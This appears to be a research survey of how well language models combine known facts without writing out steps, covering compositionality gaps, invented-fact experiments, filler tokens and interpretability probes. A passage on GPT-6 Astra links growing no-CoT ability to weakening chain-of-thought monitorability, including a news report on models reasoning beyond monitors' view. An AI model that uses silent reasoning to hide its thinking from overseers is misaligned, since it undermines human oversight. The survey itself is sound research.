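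The model trained on plain statements had mostly learned which words go together. It gave "Copperton" almost the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is". So a model can answer both sub-questions correctly without holding the facts in a form it can combine. If it has also memorised the answer to the composed question, all three correct answers may come from word associations.

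### Shortcuts that a filter misses

A search for names misses documents that use other names for the same people or things. A page might refer to the United States as "America", or to Stevie Wonder's mother by her full name, Lula Mae Hardaway. Adding aliases to the search helps, but a page can also describe "Superstition" as "Wonder's number-one hit from *Talking Book*" without giving its title. A model that has learned what this phrase refers to could still connect the song with Wonder's mother.

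The stand-in corpus may also lack text that the model was trained on, such as licensed books, private data or text written by other models, none of which outside researchers can search. The problem grows with time, because a newer model may have been trained on web pages that did not exist when the researchers filtered the questions, and perhaps on the questions themselves.

A knowledge base provides a check that doesn't depend on a text corpus. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built questions from chains of facts in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. They dropped any chain in which Wikidata directly linked two non-neighbouring entities, or in which an entity appeared in the name of an earlier one. On the remaining two-hop questions, three newer open models scored 37–64% from memory. But many pairs that Wikidata does not link are mentioned together in texts, and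 neither rule prevents a model from guessing based on the form of the question.

Even a few missed shortcuts can matter when scores are low. Suppose researchers start with 1,000 questions and a model has stored the answers to 850 of them. A filter removes 840 of these, leaving 160 questions, including ten whose answers the model has stored. If the model can't combine facts but answers those ten from memory, it will score about 6%. The best models in SOCRATES scored roughly that when the bridge was a year, so they may have done almost no latent reasoning. Missed shortcuts are a less plausible explanation for the 80% scored when the bridge was a country, since they would have to account for most of the remaining questions. Experiments with invented facts, such as those of Balesni and colleagues, avoid this uncertainty because the model cannot have stored the answers.

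## How well do models combine known facts without writing out steps?

A model may correctly answer who sang "Superstition" and who Stevie Wonder's mother was, but still fail to name the mother of the singer of "Superstition". Press and colleagues documented forward mismatches of this kind in 2022 by asking GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick describe the models as consistently failing to combine facts they could state separately.

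Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the measurement on newer models in 2025. They showed each model ten solved examples of a task, then a new case to answer. They tested the widest range of models on four tasks: giving the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, adding 100 to a number and doubling the result, naming the capital of the country where a park is, and giving the birth year of a book's author.

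| Model | Compositionality gap | Could write reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% | no |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% | no |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 74% | no |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 49% | no |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | no |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31% | yes |
| GPT-4o | 49% | no |
| o4-mini | 18% | yes |

The gap shrank by less and less as models grew, and didn't shrink at all between the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini had up to 2,000 tokens for reasoning, so their smaller gaps don't show that they were better at combining facts without writing out steps. The gap also varied widely by task, ranging from 20% to 100% for a small Llama 3 model across a larger set of 18 tasks.

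These gaps could understate how hard it is to combine facts, since the books, parks and authors are real and a model may have memorised some of the final answers.

### Invented people and cities

Balesni and colleagues made up the facts. Each of their 693 triplets consists of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The composed question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

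They trained four existing models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) on questions and answers about these characters. For 450 "demonstrated" triplets, the training data included the two sub-questions and the composed question, with the composed question answered both directly and with written steps. These examples were meant to teach the models how to combine such facts. For the other 243 "undemonstrated" triplets, the training data included only the sub-questions. Every question appeared in 30 wordings so that the models would learn the facts and not just particular sentences. They then tested the models on the composed questions about the undemonstrated triplets.

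The models recalled all the individual facts. They did well on the composed questions when they could write out the steps, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Since they knew both facts in every case, the compositionality gap was close to 100%.

Accuracy alone could hide partial success, for instance if the right city usually came second in the model's ranking. Balesni and colleagues therefore checked the probabilities that Llama and Qwen gave to the correct answers. These were about as low as the probabilities for answers taken at random from other test questions. The models seem to have given the birthplace of Russ's spouse no extra probability until they wrote down Hay's name.

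### Two failed remedies

To test whether the chance-level results came from facts being stored in the wrong order of layers, Balesni and colleagues controlled where Llama 3 8B stored them. They trained only the lowest layers, roughly the first 12 of 32, on the marriages, and then only the next 12 on the birthplaces. They then trained all the layers on composed questions, and ran the whole sequence twice. Accuracy stayed near chance. The wrong order alone could not have explained the chance-level results in any case, since about half of the fact pairs should fall in the right order by luck.

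Balesni and colleagues also tried to train the model to identify the bridge entity. For a question about where Russ's spouse was born, they rewarded the model when a hidden state in layer 10 resembled its representation of "Hay", or could be used to predict that name. The model learned to produce such hidden states for the training questions, but not for the test questions. They acknowledge that the model could also earn the reward by identifying Hay without looking up where Hay was born, and suggest that a better reward would also require the bridge entity to affect the final answer.

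### Easier settings

Llama 3 8B did better than chance when both facts about a triplet always appeared in the same training document, but this is doubtful evidence that it combined them. Balesni and colleagues point out that a document mentioning Russ and then Showing can teach the model to go straight from one to the other.

The model also succeeded without extra training when the prompt contained the two facts, mixed in random order with the facts from ten other triplets. It still had to connect the two facts, but it could read them instead of recalling them.

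The most informative experiment combined an invented fact with a real one. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that the favourite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, a fictional person, is Scala. They then asked who created her favourite language. The model might already have known that Martin Odersky created Scala. The researchers built 17 sets of about 20 invented facts each and asked 63 types of question about them. The training included no questions that required combining facts.

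The model answered more than 99% of the questions about the invented facts correctly, about 65% of those about the real facts, and about 20% of the composed questions. If it had combined the facts whenever it knew both, it would have scored

0.99 × 0.65 ≈ 64%

on the composed questions. It therefore achieved 20/64, or a little under a third, of what its knowledge allowed. This estimate treats the two kinds of knowledge as unrelated and ignores lucky guesses.

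Balesni and colleagues consider this definitive evidence of latent two-hop reasoning, because no text could have linked Nadia to Odersky. Some names may have given hints. In another of their examples, Nadia was born in Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. But a model that guessed Finland from her name would still have to recall a fact about Finland, which is the second step.

### Why the invented facts failed

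The model could combine an invented fact with a real one but not two invented facts. Balesni and colleagues suggest that the bridge entity has to play two roles. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce the name "Hay" as output. When it learns where Hay was born, it learns to start from that name as input. The internal form that suits one role may not suit the other, and writing the name down solves the problem by turning the output into an input. Balesni and colleagues were surprised that the mixed case succeeded and did not explain the difference.

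The later experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, which used facts made of meaningless symbols, suggests an answer. Their model could use a fact as a second step only if it had practiced doing so in training. A model has probably had such practice with well-known facts about Scala or Finland, since ordinary text often refers to them indirectly. Hay's birthplace never served as a second step in training. But the model in that experiment was tiny, and no one seems to have tested this explanation on the invented triplets.

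Balesni and colleagues warn that researchers who test only invented facts might conclude that models cannot reason silently at all, when the failure came from how the models had learned those facts. They call this a spurious failure. They also warn of spurious successes, in which researchers who test only real facts might mistake memorised answers for reasoning.

### Real facts that are hard to guess

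In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, published in January 2026, Greenblatt tried to avoid both errors by using real facts in unlikely combinations. Most questions start with a numerical fact, such as the age at which someone died, an element's atomic number, or the number of representatives a US state has in Congress, and use that number to identify another fact. A two-hop question might ask who won the 1937 Nobel Prize in Literature, but give the year as 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. A three-hop question asks for the birth year of the actor who won the Best Actor Oscar for a film released in 1900 plus the age at which Michael Faraday died. Faraday died at 75, and Jack Nicholson, who won for a 1975 film, was born in 1937.

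Greenblatt chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. The intermediate answers also had to vary. He left out steps that a model might process as a single familiar phrase. For example, "the 17th US president" is so often followed by "Andrew Johnson" that asking for the 17th president's birthday is closer to one hop than two.

These were the best-known results:

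| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. GPT-4's result on two hops is similar to the 7.6% that GPT-4o scored on SOCRATES, where the intermediate answer was also usually a number. Guessing could explain much of GPT-4's score, but not the newer models' scores.

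Missing knowledge explains very little of the failure. Greenblatt tested Claude Opus 4.5, which answered 99.7% of the single steps correctly and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason first. Without reasoning, it did worse than Opus 4, so it got fewer than 31% of the two-hop questions right, and its compositionality gap must have been around 70% or more. A reader of the post suggested that Opus 4.5 might be smaller than Opus 4, since it costs a third as much to use.

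Gemini 3 Pro did worse on four-hop questions than its three-hop score would suggest. A three-hop question has two points at which the model must use one result to find the next. If the model managed each of these 60% of the time, it would answer 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of the three-hop questions correctly, close to its actual 34%. By the same calculation, it would answer about 22% of the four-hop questions correctly, but it scored near chance. We would expect this drop if the model ran out of layers in which to do another lookup, though the four-hop questions may also have been harder in other ways.

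### Recalling facts together or in sequence

Greenblatt also compared results with a prediction by the researcher Leo Gao, who doubted in January 2023 that by 2026 language models would be able to combine facts without writing out steps. One of Gao's test questions was the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Euler died (92 + 76). Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. A harder question was which element's atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (lead, element 82). Gemini 3 Pro got this right in up to 80% of attempts, but Opus 4.5 never did.

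Greenblatt wrote many more questions of both kinds. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of the sums right, but only 7.3% of the questions that asked for the element with that atomic number. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89% to 36%. For a sum, a model can look up both facts at the same time and add them at the end. The harder question requires another lookup after the addition, and this extra step seems to cause most of the drop in accuracy. Answering a question that combines several facts therefore doesn't show how many steps a model can take one after another.

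Models do better when they can look up the facts in the prompt instead of recalling them. When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables containing the facts for every step, and repeated them along with the question, it correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Llama 3 8B also did better when Balesni and colleagues put the facts in its prompt. Both results suggest that recalling a fact midway through a question is harder than following a chain of facts.

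Scores also depend on which facts the questions use. On two-hop questions about facts that Greenblatt expected to be more familiar, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

### Keeping the model from reasoning first

These scores would mean little if the models had reasoned in text before answering. Greenblatt required an immediate answer and marked a response wrong if it contained anything else, apart from stock openings such as "the answer is". For Faraday's question, a response that named Jack Nicholson before giving "1937" would be marked wrong.

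Gemini 3 Pro was harder to test because users cannot turn its reasoning off. Greenblatt showed it 20 solved examples, began its reply for it, and marked the answer wrong if the service that ran the model returned any reasoning text. The service might sometimes have withheld that text, but Greenblatt thought there was a bit less than a 10% chance that this had greatly inflated the scores. He limited replies to 20 tokens, which left little room for reasoning, and raising the limit made no substantial difference. The near-chance results on four-hop questions also suggest that the model was not writing out hidden reasoning, since written steps would have made those questions easy.

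### Filler tokens and repeated questions

The scores in the table were measured with filler tokens, extra tokens with no useful content placed before the answer. Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, which raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop ones. Opus 4 improved from 17% to 31% on two-hop questions and from 5% to 7% on three-hop ones.

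The network computes a hidden state for each of these numbers in every layer, and the final token can use all of these states through attention. The filler therefore gives the model more computation, even though the numbers contain no information about Faraday or Nicholson. But because the model doesn't write the numbers itself, they can't carry results from later layers back to earlier ones, as a written step can.

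Repeating the question worked about as well. On the sums, five repeats raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 64.7% to 84.7% when the prompt contained no solved examples. One possible reason is that a model processes each token with access only to the text before it. When Euler's name first appears, the model may not yet have processed the part of the question that shows which fact about him is needed, but by the second copy it has.

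Greenblatt had earlier tested filler on competition mathematics in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, where it raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%. Models released before 2024 had not benefited. A test that omits filler may therefore underestimate what a recent model can do without writing out steps, particularly since normal use often puts plenty of other text between the question and the answer.

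Filler tokens do not always help. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), 500 filler tokens raised GPT-6 Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points, from 77%. But ten filler tokens lowered its score by about 14 points on a set of strategy questions with numerical answers.

### Models from later in 2026

Without written reasoning, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored roughly 60% on the *Omanic* questions whose four parts they knew, but this includes some lucky guesses among the four options. If a model answers a share x of the questions by reasoning and guesses at random on the rest, its accuracy is x + (1 − x)/4, so an accuracy of 60% means x is about 47%. The options may also have let the models rule out wrong answers without completing every step, which would help explain why they did so much better than the models in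 Greenblatt's four-hop test.

Gu and colleagues also found that the more sub-questions a model got wrong, the less writing out the steps helped, with no benefit when it got three of the four wrong. Written steps apparently help a model combine facts it knows but don't make up for facts it lacks.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later in the year, does far better than earlier models without written reasoning. It answered all 1,000 questions correctly in an "n-hop lookup" test with up to ten hops. It is unclear whether the model had to recall the facts or received them in the prompt, though the word "lookup" suggests the latter. If so, its score should be compared with Opus 4.5's 75% on four hops with tables rather than Gemini 3 Pro's near-chance score from memory.

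The UK AI Security Institute measured how hard a mathematics problem can be before a model needs to write out its working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's results, GPT-6 Astra solved problems without writing out its working that take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The previous limit was about 6 minutes. According to the institute, several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a similar figure, 15 to 40 minutes, based on a wider range of tasks. That estimate is rough because Astra scored 98% or more on ten of the 37 tests, and the researchers had to assume that it would fail on longer ones.

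A 40-minute problem may not require a long chain of facts, since a model could do some of the work in parallel, as with Greenblatt's sums. Even so, a model that can solve such problems without writing out steps can probably answer at least some two-hop questions.

OpenAI links models' growing ability to combine facts without written steps to some changes in architecture and to lower perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text). *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also collects evidence that models which predict text better can do more without written reasoning. The post mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which reuses some of its layers. If so, it could look up a second fact in the same layer it used for the first, as the small looped model of Zhang, Wang and colleagues apparently did.

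### Silent combination as an explanation for mismatches

Earlier models could rarely combine facts without writing out steps, so a shortcut was the natural explanation when one got the final answer right, especially if it got a sub-question wrong. With a newer model, it is also plausible that the model combined the right facts but failed to recall one of them when asked for it separately.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 composed questions. Each gets 150 right through shortcuts. The older model gets another 50 right by combining facts, and the newer one gets another 600. When a correct answer comes from a shortcut, at least one sub-answer is wrong 40% of the time, because the model may never have known the individual facts. When it comes from combining facts, the rate is 10%, due to occasional slips.

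| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 200 | 750 |
| Mismatches after a shortcut | 60 | 60 |
| Mismatches after combining facts | 5 | 60 |
| Backward mismatch rate | 32.5% | 16% |
| Share of mismatches due to shortcuts | 92% | 50% |

The newer model has a lower mismatch rate than the older one. Each of its mismatches is weaker evidence of a shortcut, while agreement between its sub-answers and final answer is stronger evidence that it combined the facts. When all three answers are right, the older model combined the facts in 45 of 135 cases (33%) and the newer one in 540 of 630 (86%). These figures would be less favourable to the newer model if it had also memorised more answers, which is plausible for a model trained on more text.

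This changes how to interpret a model that answers "radon" to the Tesla question but gives his age at death as 87. GPT-4 got fewer than one in ten questions of this kind right, so a lucky guess would be a serious possibility. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% right, so it may well have used the correct age without writing it out, then given the wrong one when asked.

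## Does the intermediate answer appear inside the model?

A model that immediately answers "Lula" writes nothing about Stevie Wonder, but if it identified him first, its hidden states should contain some trace of him. Researchers can look for that trace in open models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. This gives them evidence about the first step that doesn't depend on a separate sub-question, which a model might get wrong only because of how the question is worded.

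### Two ways to read a hidden state

The simplest way to interpret a hidden state is the logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist described in 2020. A model normally converts only its last hidden state into probabilities for the next token. With the logit lens, researchers apply the same conversion to a state from an earlier layer:

p(l) = softmax(W h(l))

Here h(l) is the hidden state after layer l, W is the matrix that maps this state to a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" gives "Stevie" a high probability, the model has probably connected the phrase with Stevie Wonder.

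The logit lens can miss information because its conversion suits the last layer, and earlier layers may represent the same thing differently. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) found in *Patchscopes* that it did poorly at predicting a model's next token from the first ten layers. It also gives only one token at a time, so "Stevie" could refer to Stevie Nicks rather than the intended singer. A high probability for a singer's name may only reflect a prediction of the next word, since people often write a singer's name after a song title.

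The researchers' own method, Patchscopes, gets the model to describe a hidden state in words. They copy the state from one run of the model into a run on a different prompt. One such prompt lists "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East" and similar entries for Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, then ends with an "x". They replace the hidden state of the "x" with the one they want to read, and the model continues the list by describing it. They tried this on states from the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B, an open model based on Llama. The model described a country in the United Kingdom when given the states from layers 1 and 2, a royal title when given those from layers 4 and 5, and Diana herself when given the one from layer 6.

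Patchscopes can produce full names and works in early layers, but Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the model can add information as it goes on computing after the researchers insert the state. Suppose the state taken from "Superstition" represents only the song. In the new run, the model may retrieve the singer's name and write "Stevie Wonder", even if it never retrieved that name while answering the composed question. Patchscopes can also miss information that the state does contain, because the words that the model generates can still draw on the original "x" in the layers below the inserted state, which may spoil the description.

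### Signs of each step

Yang and colleagues used the logit lens on 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, with three sizes of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model. Their entity recall score measures how strongly a layer points to the bridge entity:

EntRec(l) = log softmax(LayerNorm(x(l)) W)[first token of e2]

In this formula, x(l) is the output of layer l at the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge entity, and LayerNorm is a rescaling the model applies before its final conversion. For "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the score is the log probability of the start of "Stevie Wonder", measured at the end of the song title.

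One score means little by itself, so they compared it with the score for an altered prompt. They changed either the song (to "the singer of 'Thriller'") or the relation (to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). If the model identifies the singer, Stevie Wonder should score higher with the original prompt. By chance, this would happen half the time.

For the second step, they tested whether stronger recall of Stevie Wonder helps the model use what it knows about his mother. They compared the model's output probabilities for the two-hop prompt, p2, with those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", p1:

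consistency = −½ H(p2, p1) − ½ H(p1, p2), where H(q, p) = −Σ p(i) log q(i)

The sum runs over all tokens i, and scores closer to zero mean the two sets of probabilities are more alike. Suppose there were only two possible tokens and p1 gave them 90% and 10%. The score would be −0.33 if p2 were the same, and −0.95 if p2 were split evenly. The score doesn't require an answer key, so it can detect a second step even when the model is wrong about the mother. But it also rises with confidence, so two identical even splits score −0.69, lower than the −0.33 for two identical 90/10 splits.

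Yang and colleagues then linked the two scores with an intervention. They nudged the hidden state in the direction that increases recall of the bridge entity fastest:

x̂(α) = x + α ∇EntRec(x)

They count the second step as present if consistency begins to rise as α increases from zero. Chance is again 50%, which they confirmed with an untrained model. In this test, a tiny rise counts as much as a large one.

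These are the results at the layer where each was highest:

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step, song or other entity changed | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First step, relation changed | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second step | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Changing the relation tests the first step more strictly, because the song title stays in the prompt and a simple association between "Superstition" and "Stevie" cannot explain the difference. When the entity was changed, the 7B model's figure peaked in its last layer. The score there is the log probability that the next word is "Stevie", so part of that 71% may be word association.

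Larger models did better on the first step but not the second. Yang and colleagues suggest this could explain why the compositionality gap did not shrink as models grew in Press and colleagues' experiments.

Both steps succeeded together in about 40% of cases, against 25% by chance. In the 7B model the figures were 46% with the entity changed and 38% with the relation changed. But if the two steps were unrelated, we would expect them to coincide in 0.71 × 0.64, or 45%, and 0.63 × 0.64, or 40%. The combined result therefore adds little to the separate ones. Prompts where the model recalled the bridge entity were apparently no more likely than others to be ones where recalling it would help. (This is a rough check, because the peaks come from different layers.)

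Results varied widely between types of question. On single steps, many types exceeded 80%, up to 38 of the 52 for the first step and 10 for the second. For both steps together, Yang and colleagues report in their abstract strong evidence in more than 80% of cases for some types, but the threshold they used was 64%, or 0.8 × 0.8. Up to 12 types passed that threshold, and one of them, about national anthems, reached 82% in the 13B model. Yang and colleagues consider their results a possible lower bound, since they looked for one route through one layer at a time. They also included facts that the models may not have known.

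In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used Patchscopes to look for the bridge entity. They tested six open models on questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", after removing any that a model could still answer with part of the question missing ("The spouse of Imagine is"). They found the bridge entity (here, John Lennon) at the last token of the head entity (Imagine) in 41% to 78% of cases. On the SOCRATES dataset, models formed a readable bridge entity more often in the types of question they answered well.

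In Llama 2 7B, Patchscopes first produced the bridge entity around layer 9 on average, while Yang and colleagues' signal peaked in layers 20 and 31. Most of this difference probably comes from the methods. In Biran and colleagues' data, states from later layers yielded the bridge entity almost only when inserted after the final layer, which is roughly what the logit lens does. States from early layers yielded it when the model could process them further. These early states may already contain the bridge entity in a form that the logit lens can't read, or the model may retrieve it during the new run.

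The number of attempts matters too, because a single description naming John Lennon counted as a success. Biran and colleagues inserted each layer's state into every layer of the new run and generated three descriptions each time, which makes about 3,000 descriptions per question in a model with 32 layers.

### Why a late bridge entity may be useless

Biran and colleagues describe three stages. In the early layers, the state at "Imagine" comes to represent John Lennon, the bridge entity. In the middle layers, attention carries information from there to the last token of the prompt. The answer, Yoko Ono, then appears at the last token in later layers. When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 9 and the answer around layer 13 or 14.

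The sequence can fail if the model identifies Lennon only after the layers that store the fact about his spouse. To test this, Biran and colleagues collected forward mismatches, cases where a model answered the question about each fact correctly but got the composed question wrong. They recorded a hidden state from a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the state at the same token in an earlier layer, which gave the model a second pass through layers it had already used.

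| Model (layers) | Bridge entity found, whole right | Bridge entity found, whole wrong | Average layer, whole right | Average layer, whole wrong | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 56% | 41% | 8.9 | 9.1 | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 49% | 48% | 7.7 | 7.4 | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 46% | 46% | 8.9 | 11.9 | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 63% | 57% | 27.1 | 29.2 | 58% |
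| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75% | 78% | 5.4 | 4.9 | 56% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73% | 61% | 5.0 | 6.3 | 62% |

The last column is for states fed back at the final token of the prompt. Feeding them back at the end of the head entity repaired between 32% and 66%.

The bridge entity was readable almost as often in the failures as in the successes, so a missing first step cannot explain most of the failures. The evidence that the entity appeared later in the failures is weaker. It did so in four of the six models, but the delay reached three layers only in Llama 3 8B, and in the other two models the entity appeared slightly earlier.

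The repairs are better evidence, although their success rates come from a lenient test. Biran and colleagues counted a question as repaired if any pair of a later and an earlier layer gave the right answer, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. Disturbing the model could produce some right answers by chance, especially for questions with few plausible answers. A comparison with randomly altered states would show how many repairs happened this way.

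Ghandeharioun and colleagues repaired answers in a similar way with Vicuna 13B. For "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script", they replaced the state at the word "of" with the state at the end of the company's description. The model answered 23 of 46 questions correctly, compared with 9 without the replacement, where a question again counted as correct if any combination of layers worked. A state formed while processing a description could sometimes stand in for the company's name. Balesni and colleagues had suggested that writing down the bridge entity helps by turning an output into an input, and moving the state may do the same without writing anything.

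### Correct answers with one fact inactive

Even when a model answers the whole question and both parts correctly, it may not have used both facts. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) investigates which facts are active inside the model by measuring knowledge neurons, units in a feed-forward layer that contribute strongly to the answer to a single factual question. The researchers used "Which company manufactures the Holden Caprice?" to identify the neurons for one fact and "Who is the chairperson of General Motors?" to identify those for another. They then asked the model for the chairperson of the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice and measured the average activity of each group of neurons.

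They used three open models and first removed questions whose separate facts a model didn't know. If the neurons for a fact were much less active than when they asked about that fact alone, they counted it as not recalled. Correct answers to composed questions then fall into four groups:

| First fact | Second fact | Wang and colleagues' interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| recalled | recalled | the model combined the facts |
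| not recalled | recalled | shortcut, the most common kind |
| recalled | not recalled | shortcut, perhaps a direct link from head entity to answer |
| not recalled | not recalled | shortcut, rare |

This is an internal version of the table of right and wrong sub-answers, but it divides up a single row of that table. Since the models knew both facts, comparing their answers would put all these questions under "all correct". By the internal measure, many were shortcuts:

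| Model | Shortcuts, no written steps | Shortcuts, step-by-step reasoning | Shortcuts, step-by-step reasoning after examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 39% | 36% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28% | 4% | 2% |

The method probably overstates the most common kind of shortcut. The neurons for the first fact help the model output "General Motors". When the model answers the composed question immediately, it never outputs that name, so these neurons may be inactive even if it has identified the company. The neurons for the second fact help it output "Mary Barra", which is also the answer to the composed question, so they may be active whether or not the model takes a shortcut. Part of the drop in shortcuts when the model writes out its reasoning may come from writing the company's name, which activates the neurons for the first fact.

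Wang and colleagues also changed the neurons' activity. Amplifying the neurons for both facts corrected 31% to 38% of wrong answers, while amplifying randomly chosen neurons corrected 1% to 18%. They conclude that more than a third of the failures came from poor recall. Silencing the neurons for both facts made 64% to 92% of the correct answers wrong.

Silencing only the first fact had a smaller effect than the classification implies. According to the classification, the models recalled both facts in 56% to 72% of their correct answers, but silencing the first fact made at most 38% of correct answers wrong. The models may also store the fact elsewhere, or a fact's neurons may be active even when the answer doesn't depend on that fact.

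### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

If models work through a question step by step, the bridge entity should become readable in an earlier layer than the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found many cases of the opposite. They used Patchscopes on questions with two to four hops from MQuAKE, a dataset built for testing edits to a model's facts. They looked for the first bridge entity at the last token of the head entity, and for the final answer at the last token of the question. For Llama 3 8B, they counted how often the answer appeared first, among correctly answered questions where both were readable:

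| Hops | Questions | Answer appeared in an earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37% |
| 3 | 185 | 46% |
| 4 | 116 | 70% |

The averages show this reversal less clearly. At two hops, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 5 and the answer around layer 10, which agrees with Biran and colleagues. At four hops, the answer appeared first, at layer 4.2 compared with 5.6, but one of the filters Liu and colleagues used to remove unreliable descriptions reduced the difference to about 0.2 layers. In GPT-J, the other model they studied, the first bridge entity appeared before the answer on average at every number of hops.

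Random descriptions could produce some of the reversals. Liu and colleagues note that states from early layers often give noisy output, which can include common entities such as countries and cities by coincidence. Because they recorded the earliest layer where an entity appeared, a single accidental match could make an answer seem to appear earlier than it did.

Their explanation is that a model can recall likely answers from the context before it has worked out the intermediate steps. They suggest that shortcuts happen when the model relies directly on this "intuition-like" signal. To test the signal's influence, they disturbed individual hidden states and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, disturbing early-layer states near the end of the question did more damage than disturbing those at the head entity. In Llama 3 8B, the stronger model, the same disturbance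 did much less damage.

The intuition that Liu and colleagues describe could often be a guess from the form of the question, such as a famous president when the question asks for a head of state. They chose questions by whether the answers were right, which doesn't exclude guesses. Biran and colleagues did remove questions that models could answer without the head entity or the first relation, which may be one reason they saw a more orderly sequence. Removing guessable questions from MQuAKE and repeating the measurement would help show how often the early answers are guesses. A model that guesses early could still reason step by step and reach the same answer later through the bridge entity.

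### Intermediate answers in a row of dots

Greenblatt found that recent models answer more questions correctly when meaningless filler tokens follow the question. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined what happens at those tokens in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large open models. One task asked for the sum of two elements' atomic numbers, and another for a letter in the name of a capital city or an element. The letter task is two-hop because a model has to identify Chandigarh, for example, before it can give the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana.

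They applied the logit lens to the filler tokens in the upper half of the layers, subtracted each token's average probability across questions, and added up what remained. In the table, "read directly" means the intermediate answer, or both atomic numbers, ranked in the top two. "With a judge" means Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified it from a list of the 50 highest-ranking tokens, without seeing the question. Both columns cover only questions the model answered correctly.

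| Task and model | Accuracy without filler | Accuracy with filler | Read directly | With a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number, DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% | 85% | 94% |
| Sum of two atomic numbers, DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% | 35% | 82% |
| Sum of two atomic numbers, Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% | 74% | 90% |
| Letter in a name, DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% | 67% | 93% |
| Letter in a name, Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% | 62% | 90% |
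| Equations, DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% | 82% | 83% |

The judge, Sonnet, supplies some of the intermediate answers itself. When the researchers replaced both atomic numbers in the list with random ones, Sonnet still named the correct pair for 39% of DeepSeek V3's sums (down from 82%) and 28% of Kimi K2's (down from 90%), presumably by working them out from element names in the list. Brauer and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence that the judge mainly selects numbers already present, but the figures for direct reading are safer to rely on. They are still high for most tasks, and the judge succeeded only about 1% of the time with shuffled lists.

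Here too, the logit lens can't detect computation in the attention patterns or in parts of the hidden state that don't correspond to words. Brauer and colleagues chose tasks whose intermediate answers are single numbers or names, and plans or intentions may be much harder to find.

The equation task is the most useful one for the dispute about order. In one example, the variable bec is 50, cad is twice bec minus 21, and the question asks for twice cad minus 29. The model has to go through 50, 100, 79 and 158 to reach 129. In DeepSeek V3, these values became readable at successively deeper layers, in the order the equations require. Because the numbers are random, the model could not have memorised the answer or guessed it from the wording. This order supports the view that the model works through the steps in sequence, at least when every number is in the prompt, though recalling facts could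 work differently.

### Conflicting explanations of failure

These studies disagree most about why models fail to combine facts they know. When DeepSeek V3 got the sum of two atomic numbers wrong, both numbers were still readable at the filler tokens but the sum was not. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them. Wang and colleagues attribute more than a third of failures to poor recall. Liu and colleagues also find too little recall of the later facts, and find that the upper layers often fail to pick out the answer.

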